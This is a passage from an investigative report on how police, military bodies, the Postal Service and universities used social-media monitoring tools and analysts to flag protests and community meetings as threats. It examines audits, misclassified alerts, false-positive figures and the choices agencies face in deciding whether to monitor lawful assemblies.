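The Los Angeles police told The Intercept in 2020 that they had tried Dataminr but decided against a contract. By October 2023 they were receiving its alerts again. Two days after Hamas attacked Israel, Dataminr reported a "Protest mentioning Israel" that was blocking traffic in Beverly Hills. According to The Intercept, the department also got an "urgent update" about a demonstration planned for Philadelphia and notices of others in Boston and Oregon. It isn't clear whether the department wanted these or got them by mistake.

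The emails covered more than 50 protests, and the alerts about Los Angeles protests known in advance were probably the most useful to police, who need time to plan road closures. But some alerts arrived in feeds called "LA unrest" and "Domestic Demonstrations Awareness". Those titles suggest that either the department or the vendor had set up the system to look for protests, though the emails don't show which. In at least one case, the account manager personally emailed three officers about a protest, the rally at the Israeli consulate. That doesn't fit Dataminr's earlier statement that every First Alert user could see the same alerts.

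Police received tweets from complaining Taylor Swift fans under the label "L.A. Threats and Disruptions", although the fans had not assembled anywhere. It is unknown whether a program or a person filed the tweets there, but if anyone checked them before they went out, they missed the error. Neither the department nor Dataminr answered The Intercept's questions. The Intercept could not establish whether police used any of the alerts in responding to later protests over Gaza, at which they made hundreds of arrests.

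Dataminr has answered most criticism by saying that it passes on public news. The law professor Andrew Ferguson told The Intercept in 2020 that forwarding protesters' activities to police is surveillance even if a company calls it news. The distinction between news and surveillance matters because Twitter's rules forbade developers to monitor protests, although Twitter said that First Alert complied with them. Dataminr's defence doesn't address misclassification, because public information, such as complaints about Ticketmaster, can still be mislabelled as a threat.

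### A community meeting in Los Angeles

Robin Petering, a co-founder of the venue, uncovered NC4's alert about the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's meeting through a records request asking the police for every email that mentioned the venue. In the Brennan Center's *Documents Show LAPD Monitoring of Community Meeting on... LAPD Social Media Monitoring* (2022), the visiting speaker recalls a PowerPoint presentation, questions from the audience and tacos. NC4 had warned of disruptions and a possible effect on nearby "assets", which the speaker takes to mean police stations.

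The speaker attributes the wording to an analyst, but that doesn't show who or what selected the meeting. NC4 mistakenly called the meeting a protest, and its warning of disruption may have been standard text for that label, since an alert about a "Planned Protest" would normally mention crowds and closed streets.

The same request produced two days of "situational awareness" updates written by the police themselves. Besides sports fixtures, the updates listed union actions, an exhibition about the rapper Tupac Shakur and a Black Lives Matter event honouring "Mamas of the Movement". Compiling such a list does not require threat-detection software. The coalition responded with a records request about NC4, which was not named in the thousands of pages that the department had earlier given the Brennan Center. The speaker's article includes no reply from NC4 or the police.

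### ZeroFOX and two activists in Baltimore

In spring 2015, people in Baltimore protested and rioted over the death of Freddie Gray, a young Black man injured in police custody. ZeroFOX, a Baltimore company that sells protection against threats on social media, wrote a "crisis management" report on the unrest. The report labelled 62 individuals "threat actors" and 187 "threat influencers", according to The Independent's *#BlackLivesMatter activists were 'monitored by cyber security firm'*.

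Two of the threat actors were DeRay Mckesson and Johnetta Elzie, well-known Black Lives Matter organisers who had taken part in the protests. Brandon Ellington Patterson reported in Mother Jones that ZeroFOX rated them "high" in severity, called the threat "physical" and recommended an "immediate response". The Institute of the Black World's *During Bmore Uprising City Officials Criminalized Hashtags* reports that the company did so because they were key organisers with "massive followings". A large following is not evidence that an organiser plans to hurt anyone.

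ZeroFOX was also dealing with real problems. Hackers had knocked out the city's website, and ZeroFOX recommended stronger cyber defences against two other accounts. Police Magazine (2015), citing the Baltimore Sun, reported that ZeroFOX employees found many photographs of supposed looting were years old and often came from other countries. That work was valuable and could have stopped police from blaming Baltimore's protesters for looting that never happened there.

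People did at least some of the analysis, but nobody has established whether an employee or a program assigned the "high" and "physical" labels. The criterion was wrong in either case. ZeroFox's commercial interests may have contributed, since a firm trying to persuade a city that it needs help has a reason to find high-severity threats. The Source's *Cybersecurity Firm ZeroFox Classifies #BlackLivesMatter Organizers As Security Threat* quotes the subject line of the company's correspondence with city officials: "IMMEDIATE CALL to ACTION: ZeroFOX needs to help Baltimore City ASAP."

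The report became public that July after records requests by the Baltimore Sun and CityExplainer, a local news site. Neither ZeroFOX nor the Baltimore police immediately responded to questions about it.

### The Postal Service and protests on the right

The US Postal Inspection Service, the Postal Service's law enforcement arm, ran the Internet Covert Operations Program (iCOP). The program mostly helped inspectors investigate mail theft and drugs sent by mail. By February 2021, its analysts had a tool that constantly searched websites and social media for preset keywords.

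On 16 March 2021 iCOP issued a bulletin about protests planned for 20 March. The Federalist's *The U.S. Postal Service Is Monitoring Americans’ Social Media Activity* (2021) identifies the event as the World Wide Rally for Freedom and Democracy, a protest against Covid lockdowns and 5G networks. The Daily Wire, a conservative news site, quotes the analysts as saying that organisers were using several platforms, "to include right-wing leaning Parler and Telegram accounts". The analysts described some of what they had found as threats but, according to the blog Legal Insurrection, acknowledged that "no intelligence is available to suggest the legitimacy of these threats".

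Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, later obtained more of iCOP's bulletins, covering September 2020 to April 2021. *Postal Service Monitored Protests in 2020 and 2021* (Birle, 2022) reported that they included protests for gun rights and against Joe Biden. The analysts predicted that Parler's shutdown in January 2021 would hinder anyone planning a protest like that of 6 January. So soon after the attack on the Capitol, some agency had reason to watch such platforms for plans of violence, but it is less obvious that this should have been the Post Office's job.

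The day after Yahoo News revealed the postal service's programme, James Comer, Jim Jordan and 30 other Republicans in Congress demanded a briefing. The House Oversight Committee's *Republican Leaders Demand Answers from USPS Regarding Spying on Americans’ Online Activity* (2021) reproduces their letter. They objected to the encroachment on Americans' "private lives and discourse", but argued that such work, if necessary at all, belonged to professional intelligence agencies. An article from the office of Rep. Nancy Mace, who signed the letter, says Congress had not previously known about the programme. Comer and Carolyn Maloney, the committee's Democratic chair, then asked for an audit.

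The USPS Office of Inspector General's *U.S. Postal Inspection Service's Online Analytical Support Activities* (2022) reports that, for two months in early 2021, one of the tool's ten search profiles included terms such as "protest", "attack" and "destroy" but none connected with the mail. The programme manager told the auditors that iCOP had left out postal terms on purpose, to catch threats broadly and check for a link to the mail afterwards. The auditors concluded that these searches exceeded the Inspection Service's legal authority.

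The software's operators chose its keywords, and managers had no rule requiring a lawyer to approve the keywords. Nobody can say whether the tool or an analyst found the posts in the March bulletin, because the analysts kept almost nothing except finished reports. The keywords do not show a political preference, since "protest" matches a march for police reform as easily as one against lockdowns.

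The auditors also read 70 iCOP reports on threats not tied to specific investigations. They found no stated link to the mail in 18 of them, 17 of which were about protests. Other protest reports did state a link, for instance by giving the number of nearby postal facilities and their distance from the planned gathering. A post office manager could use that information to move a delivery van or close early, whatever the protest was about.

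Postal managers insisted in a nine-page dissent, quoted by Linn's Stamp News, that every search the auditors had reviewed "has a postal nexus", meaning a connection with the mail. They argued that a search's purpose had to have this connection, but its keywords did not. That is reasonable in principle, since someone planning to burn down a post office may never type the word "post". But the auditors replied that iCOP had not recorded the purposes of its searches, so nobody could check them.

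Managers defended the sparse records by pointing to limits on what the Postal Service may store about people's exercise of First Amendment rights. Deleting posts about a march does protect the people who wrote them, but only the agency is protected when it also deletes the search terms and the reason for the search.

The service's lawyers began reviewing keywords, and in April 2021 one of them recommended removing "protest" from another profile to protect constitutional rights. After first refusing, managers agreed in 2023 to take steps to require inspectors' requests and analysts' reports to state a link to the mail, as the USPS Office of Inspector General's *Audit Resolution* (2023) from February confirms. A second *Audit Resolution* (2023), from April, covers record-keeping.

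### Opponents of data centres in Philadelphia

The bulletin on AI data centres by Philadelphia's fusion centre presented weak evidence as a threat, with no sign that its analysts used a special tool. They cited news articles, a journal article and open-source reports from the Department of Homeland Security, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers could* (2026). No author or software product is named. A program might have helped to find the posts behind the federal reports, but there is no public evidence that one did.

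The analysts warned that three planned data centres in the region could attract protests, rather than flagging a single event, and they cited posts by opponents. The Intercept found that, besides the talk of explosives, the examples included a Facebook meme and references to the anti-robot movement in the novel *Dune*.

The analysts concluded from this material, with "medium confidence", that data centres in the region could face physical or cyber attacks. The talk of explosives deserved follow-up. But if the people who posted it were dangerous, police needed to identify them, and three pages on the general mood, including "disruptive First Amendment activity", would not have helped much. The analysts erred in their reasoning and in the indicators they used.

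The fusion centre sent the bulletin through a national police network. The Inquirer could not independently verify the document and reported no arrest or police visit resulting from it. Sergeant Eric Gripp, a police spokesman, declined to discuss the bulletin or to say whether the monitoring continued. He said the centre respects lawful protest and that its assessments are meant to support public safety decisions.

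### Critics of Flock cameras

The Orange County bulletin seems to have concerned Costa Mesa, a city in the county, because the published file's name includes the words "flock out of costa". Flock's cameras read number plates, and Costa Mesa had 46 plate readers. Voice of OC's *Will Costa Mesa Ditch License Plate Surveillance Cameras After Cop Stalking Scandal* (2026) reports that residents had spent months asking the council to end the contract. Their worry had some basis, because in April a man named Josett had pleaded guilty to offences that included illegally accessing the police department's plate-reader system.

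Koebler reported that the analysts asked police to look for "unusual questions or behavior" and "excessive clothing". At a meeting about surveillance, unusual questions might include how long the city keeps its data. The analysts also listed chanting and refusing to leave the podium on time. Both can delay a meeting, but the chair can usually deal with them. The analysts said that supporters of the cameras might also cause confrontations, and that police should take threats against organisers as seriously as threats against officials.

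No software appears in the published text, so the responsibility lies with the analysts and whatever policy led them to send event planning through a threat channel. The analysts added that the centre reports on protected activity only for "operational planning" and to keep demonstrators and the public safe, according to Bot Mutiny's *Orange County Fusion Center Warned Police to Watch Anti-Flock Council Meetings* (2026). Nobody has reported police acting on the bulletin at a council meeting.

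Other fusion centres had crimes to report. Vandals had damaged or destroyed a few dozen Flock cameras around the country, according to 404 Media's *The Government is Monitoring Anti-Flock TikTok and Instagram Accounts*, and people on social media were explaining how to do it. Analysts in north Florida listed seven damaged or missing cameras in the state, which is ordinary and useful police work. They also noted in the same bulletin that 11 Florida cities had signed up for a week of public meetings and marches organised by DeFlock, a project that maps the cameras.

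Listing the meetings alongside the vandalism encourages officers to treat them as part of it. In an earlier bulletin, analysts went further and wrote that the DeFlock movement encouraged its supporters to destroy cameras. Its founder, Will Freeman, denied this and said that some of the posts came from accounts using the name without permission. If he is right, the analysts attributed strangers' posts to an organisation because of a shared name, much as Dataminr confused a judge with an investment adviser. Flock said that people have every right to make their voices heard but damaging its equipment is a crime. The analysts had clearly followed social media, but 404 Media did not name any tool they used.

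Opposition to Flock's cameras isn't limited to one party. 404 Media's *Smear Campaign Says Anti-Flock Movement Is Chinese Propaganda* quotes a report that attributed 81% of a set of posts about Flock and data centres to conservative or libertarian accounts. The figure deserves little weight, because the set included only posts whose politics the report's writers could classify, and 404 Media considers the report a smear. Even so, the figure makes it hard to describe these bulletins as targeting the left.

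### The cases by political side and source of error

| Case | Politics of those flagged | Source of the error | Did software do the flagging? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroFOX, Baltimore, 2015 | Left | Criterion: size of following | Not shown |
| Dataminr, Minneapolis, 2020 | Left | Police request, according to one insider | Not shown; people wrote captions |
| Postal Service, 2020–21 | Right, in the bulletins reported here | Analysts' keywords and missing rules | Yes for the keyword searches; not shown for the March bulletin |
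| Dataminr, US Marshals, 2022 | Mostly left, some right | Broad topics; unclear for slang and names | Search terms triggered alerts; people wrote captions |
| NC4, Los Angeles, 2022 | Left | Wrong type of event; unclear who chose it | Not shown |
| Dataminr, Los Angeles, 2023–24 | Mostly left; Swift fans neither | Feed settings, probably; unclear for Swift fans | Not shown for most; a person sent at least one |
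| Philadelphia, data centres, 2025 | Mixed | Analysts' reasoning and indicators | No software named |
| Orange County, Flock, 2026 | Mixed | Analysts and choice of channel | No software named |
| Other Flock bulletins, 2026 | Mixed | Analysts' mixing of meetings with vandalism | No tool named |

The table lists more cases involving the left than the right, but that doesn't mean the tools or the agencies make more errors against the left. These cases became public because someone leaked a document or asked for one, and people tend to ask about causes they care about. The Intercept asked the Marshals for records and got about 800 of nearly 5,000 relevant pages. A different 800 pages might have included more anti-abortion rallies, or fewer protests of any kind.

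The list also leaves out the alerts that were right and the protests that nobody flagged, so no one can use it to calculate how often a tool wrongly flags a protest or wrongly misses one. The postal auditors came closest to providing an error rate, because they counted the reports they read as well as the ones they faulted. However, they found only that 18 of 70 reports lacked a stated link to the mail, and a report on a peaceful march could pass that test by mentioning a nearby post office.

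## Rallies and protests flagged on military bases and campuses

A mistaken alert about a lawful assembly can do harm on a military base or campus even if police never act on it. Commanders and university administrators have much more power over airmen and students than city police have over a marcher who has broken no law. A commander can put an airman's career in doubt with one message, and a university can suspend or expel a student through its own disciplinary process, without going to court.

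### The Minot text message

The Dakota Patriot Rally, which alarmed Minot Air Force Base in November 2023, was a fundraiser with a meal and a live auction at the state fairgrounds. It took place on Friday 17 November, according to Minot Daily News' *Air Force leadership addresses controversial message*. The main speaker was Tyler Bowyer, chief operating officer of Turning Point Action, which had not organised the event.

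That day a master sergeant texted the wing's first sergeants, the senior enlisted members who look after each unit's personnel. The sergeant called Bowyer's group "alt-right" and warned that the crowd "could be confrontational to military members". The sergeant also mentioned a shooting in Minot without saying whether it was connected to the rally. Minot police told Fox News that it was not. The shooting happened in the north-west of the city, and the fairgrounds are in the far east. Jay Lundeen, an organiser of the rally and a local Republican chairman, said that half the people at such events were current or former members of the military.

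The most serious part was the closing warning that participation with such groups could jeopardise airmen's military service. *Rep. Jim Banks Demands That Air Force Justify Threatening Airmen's Careers* (Burrow, 2023) points out that Air Force rules let airmen attend partisan rallies as spectators if they are off duty and out of uniform. An airman who only wanted to eat dinner and listen to Bowyer was therefore free to go. But few junior airmen would look up the regulation and risk their careers on their own reading of it.

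Base security corrected the message internally after 52 minutes. By then people had screenshots of the original, and one reached a popular Facebook page for airmen. The base made no public statement until 21 November, four days after the rally, when the story was already national news. Senator Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican, asked why a base that had fixed the error within an hour took days to tell the public, Federal Times reported. The message concerned a public event and named a political group, so it needed a public correction more than most mistaken texts would.

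The base blamed "incorrect data", which base security had "picked up", according to Minot Daily News. Neither the base nor the Air Force explained in its published statements what the data was or where it came from. It could equally have been an alert from a threat-assessment tool, a web search or a tip from a colleague. Representative Jim Banks, who chaired a House subcommittee on military personnel, demanded that the Air Force explain the "potential concern" behind the message. The published accounts contain no answer, and there is no evidence that AI was involved.

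Bad data could explain only part of the message. A faulty source might have supplied the wrong type of event or a false link to the shooting, but a person wrote the warning about careers, which misstated Air Force policy. Cramer saw "left-leaning political activism" in the incident. The wording is some evidence of bias, since "alt-right" is a hostile label for a mainstream conservative group, but one sergeant's text can't show what the rest of the Air Force thinks.

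### Training slides at Fort Liberty

Soldiers may apply a mistake from a training course for years. In 2024, soldiers who guarded the gates of Fort Liberty, an Army base in North Carolina, attended an anti-terrorism briefing whose slides listed two anti-abortion organisations, National Right to Life and Operation Rescue, alongside the Islamic State and the Ku Klux Klan. The slides also listed the animal-rights group PETA, apparently because their author had confused it with the Animal Liberation Front, which has a history of firebombing. *Botched Army Security Briefing Labeled Anti-Abortion, Animal Activist Groups as Potential Terrorists*, the source of these details, describes PETA as nonviolent and says the two anti-abortion groups have no record of violence.

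An Army spokesperson said a local garrison employee had developed the slides, and that the Army would stop using them and review future training products. The person who taught the class had not written it. So this was a human error, and it seems nobody who knew enough to catch it reviewed the slides before the class.

A year later the Secretary of the Army, Dan Driscoll, apologised to the anti-abortion groups and said that the Army had reviewed its security training materials across all commands. He added in the U.S. Army's *Secretary of the Army statement on pro-life groups being mischaracterized* (2025) that the Army does not regard "state-issued pro-life license plates" as indicators of terrorism. A gate guard who treated the plates as an indicator could have stopped a driver for a legal slogan. Driscoll called the previous administration's response inadequate. His apology did not mention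 PETA, whose supporters had the same complaint about the slides.

Being on such a list matters more to soldiers than to civilians because, shortly before the briefing, the Army had adopted policies that made it easier to punish soldiers for expressing radical views, even off duty. The policies generally cover speech that supports systemic discrimination or violence against the government, so they would not cover joining an anti-abortion lobby. But an officer who had seen the lobby labeled a terrorist group in the slides might think they did.

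### TALON and the anti-war movement

The Pentagon had filed peaceful meetings as threats on a much larger scale two decades earlier, using reports from people rather than AI. The Air Force devised the Threat and Local Observation Notice, or TALON, in 2001 for a neighbourhood-watch scheme around its bases, and the Pentagon extended it to all the services in 2003. Soldiers and members of the public reported anything they found suspicious. An office called the Counterintelligence Field Activity stored the reports unverified in a database that eventually held about 13,000.

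In December 2005, NBC News obtained a secret list of more than 1,500 "suspicious incidents" from a ten-month period. According to Democracy Now! (2005), the list included anti-nuclear protests in Nebraska on the anniversary of the Nagasaki bombing and meetings at a Quaker meeting house in Florida about opposing military recruitment. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which sued for the records, found that the Pentagon had kept reports of demonstrations even after judging them "not credible" as threats. The ACLU's *No Real Threat* adds that some of the protests were far from any military installation.

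The ACLU's *Documents Shed New Light on Pentagon Surveillance of Peace Activists* traces some of the reports to local police, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI's terrorism task forces rather than to worried bystanders. A federal agent was the source for reports on protests that a Quaker peace group had organised or supported. An entry in the database could therefore look like a military finding when it was another agency's note about a demonstration.

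The Department of Defense Inspector General's *The Threat and Local Observation Notice (TALON) Report Program* (2007) examined 1,131 reports that the counterintelligence office had deleted between 2 December 2005 and 18 January 2006.

| Deleted TALON reports | Number |
|---|---:|
| All those examined | 1,131 |
| About protests, by the counterintelligence office's count | 186 |
| About protests, by the auditors' count | 263 |
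| Of those 263, reports of something that had taken place | 157 |
| Of those 157, reports involving criminal acts | 75 |

The auditors reasoned that the military was justified in reporting protests to local commanders because about half of the events involved crimes, but that share is weaker evidence than it seems. The auditors counted vandalism, theft and violence against recruiters or recruiting offices as "protests and demonstrations", so a brick thrown through a recruiting office window would have raised both the number of protests and the share that involved crime. They also left out the 106 reports that did not describe anything that had happened. Including them lowers the share from 48% to 29%. Even 29% is a poor measure of how often ordinary anti-war protests turn criminal, because people filed these reports when something had worried them.

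The 75 reports of crimes had some value, since a commander would want to know about an attack on a recruiting office. The problem was that the database kept them together with reports on Quaker meetings.

The auditors concluded that the military had collected the information legally, for law enforcement and to protect its forces. A Pentagon directive forbade gathering information on people solely because they opposed government policy, but allowed it when essential to protect military property and personnel. The directive also required the military to destroy information on outside people and groups within 90 days unless someone had authority to keep it. The counterintelligence office broke the 90-day rule. Its software couldn't identify the reports due for review, and analysts couldn't delete them without help from the technical staff, because nobody had considered oversight when specifying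 the database.

People misclassified lawful meetings as suspicious incidents, and software contributed to the failure to remove the reports. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Threat Database Kept Reports It Shouldn’t Have* reported that the Pentagon's own review found less than 2% of the 13,000 reports to be improper. That could still mean more than 200 reports. The auditors found that the deleted protest reports identified 104 organisations and 38 people.

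In March 2006 the Pentagon restricted the system to possible international terrorism. A year later the Pentagon's intelligence chief asked for permission to end it, citing its poor results and its poor image in Congress and the press.

### The Dutch army's pandemic experiment

The Dutch army used software to follow public opinion. In March 2020 it set up the Land Information Manoeuvre Centre (LIMC) to help the authorities understand the Covid pandemic. The centre began with infection numbers and intensive-care beds, but by June its analysts were also writing weekly reports on disinformation, such as stories about 5G masts and Bill Gates. They used a media-monitoring tool that summarised what people were publishing.

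That month the analysts also produced a special report on a demonstration against coronavirus measures in The Hague. *Grondslag gezocht* ("Legal basis sought"), by the independent commission Onderzoekscommissie LIMC, mentions the report but does not describe its contents, so it is unclear whether the analysts called the demonstration a threat. NL Times' *Defense secretly data mining among Dutch since start of Covid crisis* (2020), which summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, says that soldiers followed the protest groups Viruswaarheid and the Yellow Vests for months. They also watched people who had set fire to 5G masts, according to DutchNews' *Dutch armed forces collected info about domestic dissidents* (2020). Arson is a matter for the police, and the army was wrong to study it in the same programme as people who merely distrusted the government.

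The centre sent its reports to as many as 94 addresses, about half of them outside the defence ministry, including the national police and the country's counter-terrorism coordinator. A police officer who received a military report on a protest group could easily have assumed that someone had judged the group dangerous.

Researchers and officials disagree about how intrusive the work was. In *Innovating Algorithmic Warfare*, Gould, Hoijtink and colleagues (2023) studied 1,600 pages of internal documents and concluded that the army had unlawfully tracked citizens and used algorithms to predict their sentiment and behaviour. The commission found no sign that analysts had searched for particular individuals or kept profiles of them. The ministry's data protection officer, the Functionaris voor Gegevensbescherming Avg Defensie (2021), found that the centre had not processed personal data on a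 large scale, and called what it did collect "by-catch".

These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the officials were mostly counting personal data while the researchers were looking at how the army studied a whole society. A tool can follow a movement, and an analyst can misjudge it, without either recording names. The commission also held that the work would have been unlawful even if the centre had processed no personal data, since no civilian authority had asked for it and the army had in effect deployed itself at home.

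This was a failure of policy. Gould and colleagues describe commanders who wanted to try out methods they could later use in war, and who pressed on despite objections from lawyers and some of the centre's own staff. The commission was more sympathetic. It also blamed the crisis and outdated rules, and it credited the staff with useful work on hospital capacity, but it agreed that army leaders had not taken the legal warnings seriously enough. The defence minister stopped the centre's data collection in November 2020 and apologised the following May to the people whose statements it had processed.

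### What newer base-protection tools collect

Air Mobility Command, which runs the US Air Force's transport and refuelling aircraft, has ordered an AI tool from a start-up called Base Operations. DefenseScoop's *Air Mobility Command enlists AI to better spot and track threats* reports that the tool will draw on more than 25,000 data sources and give any location in the world a threat score from 0 to 100. The start-up's chief executive, Cory Siskind, said it was building special datasets on small drones, foreign ownership of land near bases, and port security, but she did not mention demonstrations.

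It is still unclear whether the tool counts protests and rallies. Siskind also said that the system processes data on more than 200 million "incidents", a word that could cover a burglary, a riot or a peaceful march. If marches count, a rally at a fairground could raise the score of the surrounding area, and a commander who saw only the number would not know why. A buyer could find out whether they count by asking for the list of incident types. Some military customers can receive protest alerts, since Dataminr markets First Alert to the National Guard and sends such alerts to the police.

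### Social Sentinel and campus protests

Colleges paid Social Sentinel, a company co-founded by a former campus police chief, to scan social media for students who might kill themselves or attack others. Its software compared public posts with a library of more than 450,000 words and phrases, according to Hultquist's *Social Sentinel*. Navigate360, an Ohio company, bought the business in 2020 and later renamed the service Navigate360 Detect.

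The Dallas Morning News and an investigative reporting programme at the University of California, Berkeley, found that at least 37 colleges had used the service since 2015, some of them to follow protests (*Tracked*, Pulitzer Center, 2022). In 2017, before a town hall meeting with a US senator, a police analyst at Kennesaw State University in Georgia entered details of demonstrators and protest groups into the service on her supervisors' instructions. In a briefing on the event, a colleague singled out the liberal network Indivisible and cited the conspiracy theory that George Soros was paying protesters. The colleague also identified a 19-year-old activist who studied at another college. The department also used the service to monitor protests against President Trump's travel ban and against the university's own chancellor.

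At the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, campus police used the tool in 2018 to find posts about protests against Silent Sam, a Confederate statue. A Social Sentinel employee entered the keywords. The police had a real crime to worry about, since protesters pulled the statue down that August, but a keyword search also collects posts from people who only wanted the university to remove the statue, or wanted it to stay.

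Three years earlier, the same department had asked the state's investigation bureau for similarly broad monitoring of protesters on both sides of the abortion debate. The bureau used Geofeedia to search for "#feminist" and "#studentsforlife", and also for "#unc", which any student might have used to post about a basketball game.

North Carolina A&T may have used the tool to find criticism of itself. After a cheerleader said that her coaches had mishandled her rape complaint, a Social Sentinel employee suggested search phrases to the university's social media manager. The manager replied, "Yes, please add these in." The phrases included "NC A&T sexual violence", according to the Georgetown Free Speech Project's *Investigation shows campus police across the country used surveillance program*. The university denied monitoring the demonstrations and said that the company had been trying to sell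 it an extra feature. The reporters found no evidence that the feature cost more.

In all these cases, the software found what people had set it to search for, so a more accurate program would only have found more posts about the protests.

The company encouraged this use while denying it in public. In a sales paper on demonstrations, which it sent to at least four colleges, it promised that alerts could reveal "leaders or agitators who may want a confrontation with law enforcement". Its representatives wrote to other colleges about "mitigating" and "forestalling" protests. Yet in 2015 the company had proposed a rule to the University of North Texas that would have barred the company from monitoring protests unless they threatened public safety. The Kennesaw State searches would have been much harder to justify if the company had written that rule into its contracts.

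Navigate360's chief executive, J.P. Guilbault, said that the service could not monitor protests and that "the word protest is not even in our engines". He declined to discuss what happened before his company bought the business, and Navigate360 called the investigation inaccurate and out of date. His statement could be true of the standard phrase library, because the protest searches at Chapel Hill used a separate list that customers could add terms to. But the police chief at North Central Texas College, which was still a customer in 2022, told the reporters that protests were "one of the buzzwords" her college monitored.

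### What "99% false" measures

A dozen school officials raised concerns about Social Sentinel's performance, and some put its false positive rate at close to 99%, according to the Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023). These officials almost certainly meant the share of alerts that were false, because they saw the alerts but not the posts the software ignored. Statisticians usually use "false positive rate" for the share of harmless posts that are wrongly flagged, which can be far lower. If the software scanned 100,000 harmless posts and one real threat, and sent 100 alerts of which one was correct, 99% of the alerts would be false, but only about 0.1% of the harmless posts would have been flagged.

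The 99% was also an estimate based on the impressions of officials, who may have had different ideas of what counted as a correct alert. The reporters collected nearly 4,200 flagged posts and counted the words in them, but did not calculate the 99% from them. The figure also does not show how many alerts concerned protests.

NC State, another North Carolina university, said of its decision to drop the service, "The product did not function as expected." The investigation found no evidence that an alert had saved any student's life, and two senior officials at Chapel Hill said in 2020 that they knew of no case in which the service had helped prevent violence there. Prevention is hard to prove, since a student who gets help in time leaves no incident to count. But colleges paid for the service for years, and the people running it should have seen some successes if it worked.

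Chapel Hill ended its contract after the investigation appeared.

### Campuses since 2023

The protests over Gaza in spring 2024 gave universities a new reason to monitor students. The University of Houston had a contract with Dataminr, which sent First Alert emails to its communications officials. The Intercept's *How Corporate Partnerships Powered University Surveillance of Palestine Protests* (2025) reports that one administrator received more than 900 of these emails in April 2024, or about 30 a day. It is unclear how many of them were about protests. The officials forwarded alerts to the campus police.

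One alert quoted a message from the Telegram channel "Ghosts of Palestine" announcing that Houston students were rising up for Gaza and demanding an end to genocide. The excerpt The Intercept published contains a political demand and no threat, so on that evidence the alert misclassified a protest as an incident of concern. The Intercept attributes the selection to Dataminr's algorithm, but company insiders said in 2020 that people did most of the monitoring for police, and the Houston emails don't show whether a person helped produce this alert. Neither the university nor Dataminr responded to questions. The channel was semi-private, which makes it harder to describe Dataminr's work as passing on public news.

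Dataminr also has campus customers outside the United States. At the University of Sydney, it picked up a tweet by the historian David Brophy advertising a teach-out, a public lesson held as a protest, organised by the staff union. The student newspaper Honi Soit reported that the alert went to a manager in campus security. Brophy worked for the university, so it could have asked him about the event if it wanted to plan for the crowd.

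University administrators can monitor protests without software. At the University of Connecticut, they followed an encampment closely enough for one to report early in the morning that the students were "just beginning to wake up". When protesters blocked a factory belonging to Pratt & Whitney, a military contractor and major donor to the university, administrators asked campus police to find out whether any of the ten people arrested were students, and none were. An administrator had written that the company's chief executive was pressing for action, which both the company and the university denied. Regardless of whether he was, the emails show that administrators were worried about a donor's opinion as well as safety. Police may also want to please powerful people, but unlike university administrators, they can't expel students to do so.

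Kirk Wolff, a student at the University of Virginia, said the university threatened to expel him for a one-man sit-in. The university did not respond to The Intercept. Nothing in Wolff's account suggests that a tool had flagged him. He said many people had wanted to join him but were afraid the university would turn over their information. Universities have since given student and staff files to the Trump administration for its investigations of campus antisemitism, though The Intercept does not report that the files included alerts from monitoring tools.

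## Deciding whether to monitor an assembly at all

The Postal Inspection Service never recorded why it was searching for the word "protest". If asked for a reason in advance, managers might have said they wanted to know which streets would be closed, which they could have found out with a phone call. An agency that expects a rally has roughly four choices. It can leave the event alone, collect only the logistics, search only for threats of violence, or fully monitor the organisers and their themes.

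### What each choice gains and costs

An agency that leaves an event alone runs no searches and creates no file on anyone, but it still gets emergency calls, tips and permit applications. It may be surprised by the size of a crowd, and it will miss a threat that nobody reports. That risk is small for a weekly community meeting like the one in Los Angeles that NC4 listed as a "Planned Protest".

Logistics means the time, place, likely size and effect on traffic. Organisers will often supply these details if asked, and an officer can use them to plan road closures without collecting names or knowing the cause. But an officer won't learn from them that someone is bringing a rifle. A list of dates can also turn into a watch list if the agency sends it through a channel meant for reporting threats, as the analysts in Orange County did.

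An agency that searches only for threats looks for talk of weapons, attacks or targets and discards the rest. This may catch a plan that nobody would have reported. However, the software has to scan a great many innocent posts to find the few relevant ones, many of the matches will be jokes or boasts, and it will miss attackers who are careful not to post.

Full monitoring adds the organisers' accounts, their supporters, their slogans and their mood. An analyst who has followed a group for months can tell its usual bluster from something new. But full monitoring also creates a government file on people's politics and tempts analysts to find whatever their boss expects. During the 2020 protests in Portland, Oregon, the Office of Intelligence and Analysis, an arm of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), compiled at least 34 background reports on people arrested there. Its acting head was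 convinced that someone was coordinating the violence and hoped the reports would identify a mastermind, according to an internal review quoted by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2023). The review also found that staff came under pressure to link the protests to Antifa, a loose far-left movement, without strong intelligence. Managers were responsible for that failure, and a better search tool would only have given them more material.

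### The case for monitoring

People who favour monitoring argue first that it keeps people safe, including protesters. Police who learn that two hostile groups plan to use the same square can keep them apart. Police in Washington had good reason to worry about such clashes in late 2020. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Handling of Its Confidential* (2024) cites a police count of 21 arrests and four injured officers at a march for Donald Trump on 14 November. Many of the violent incidents there were between marchers and counter-protesters. The next such march, on 12 December, led to 30 arrests, and someone stabbed two people affiliated with the Proud Boys, a far-right group.

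Analysts also value the time these tools save. Staff at the FBI's Washington office wrote that Dataminr's alerts spared them "scrolling through social media looking for concerning posts" and left more time for working with other agencies. *Use of Open Source Information by the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2025), a staff report from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, calls public information "among the least intrusive means of investigation". That is a fair description when investigators would otherwise use an informant, but most marches would otherwise not be investigated at all.

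Missing a real threat can also do serious harm. The rioters who broke into the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 committed hundreds of assaults on police officers, and the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee says they contributed to at least nine deaths. An agency gets no credit for correctly ignoring a hundred peaceful marches, but people will remember for decades that it missed an attack like this one.

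These are strong reasons to collect logistical information and, where there is some sign of violence, to search for threats, but weaker reasons for full monitoring. Police can separate two crowds without knowing who founded either group or what it thinks about immigration, and they can learn about a group's street fighting from arrest records.

### What the Washington police asked for

The police in Washington eventually made the threats-only choice, with some prompting from a vendor. On 19 December 2020, the lieutenant who had complained to Dataminr about the misplaced Baltimore alert also asked for "any additional filters or triggers" that would find more information about the protest planned for 6 January. The reason given was that the event was tied to the two earlier marches that had turned violent.

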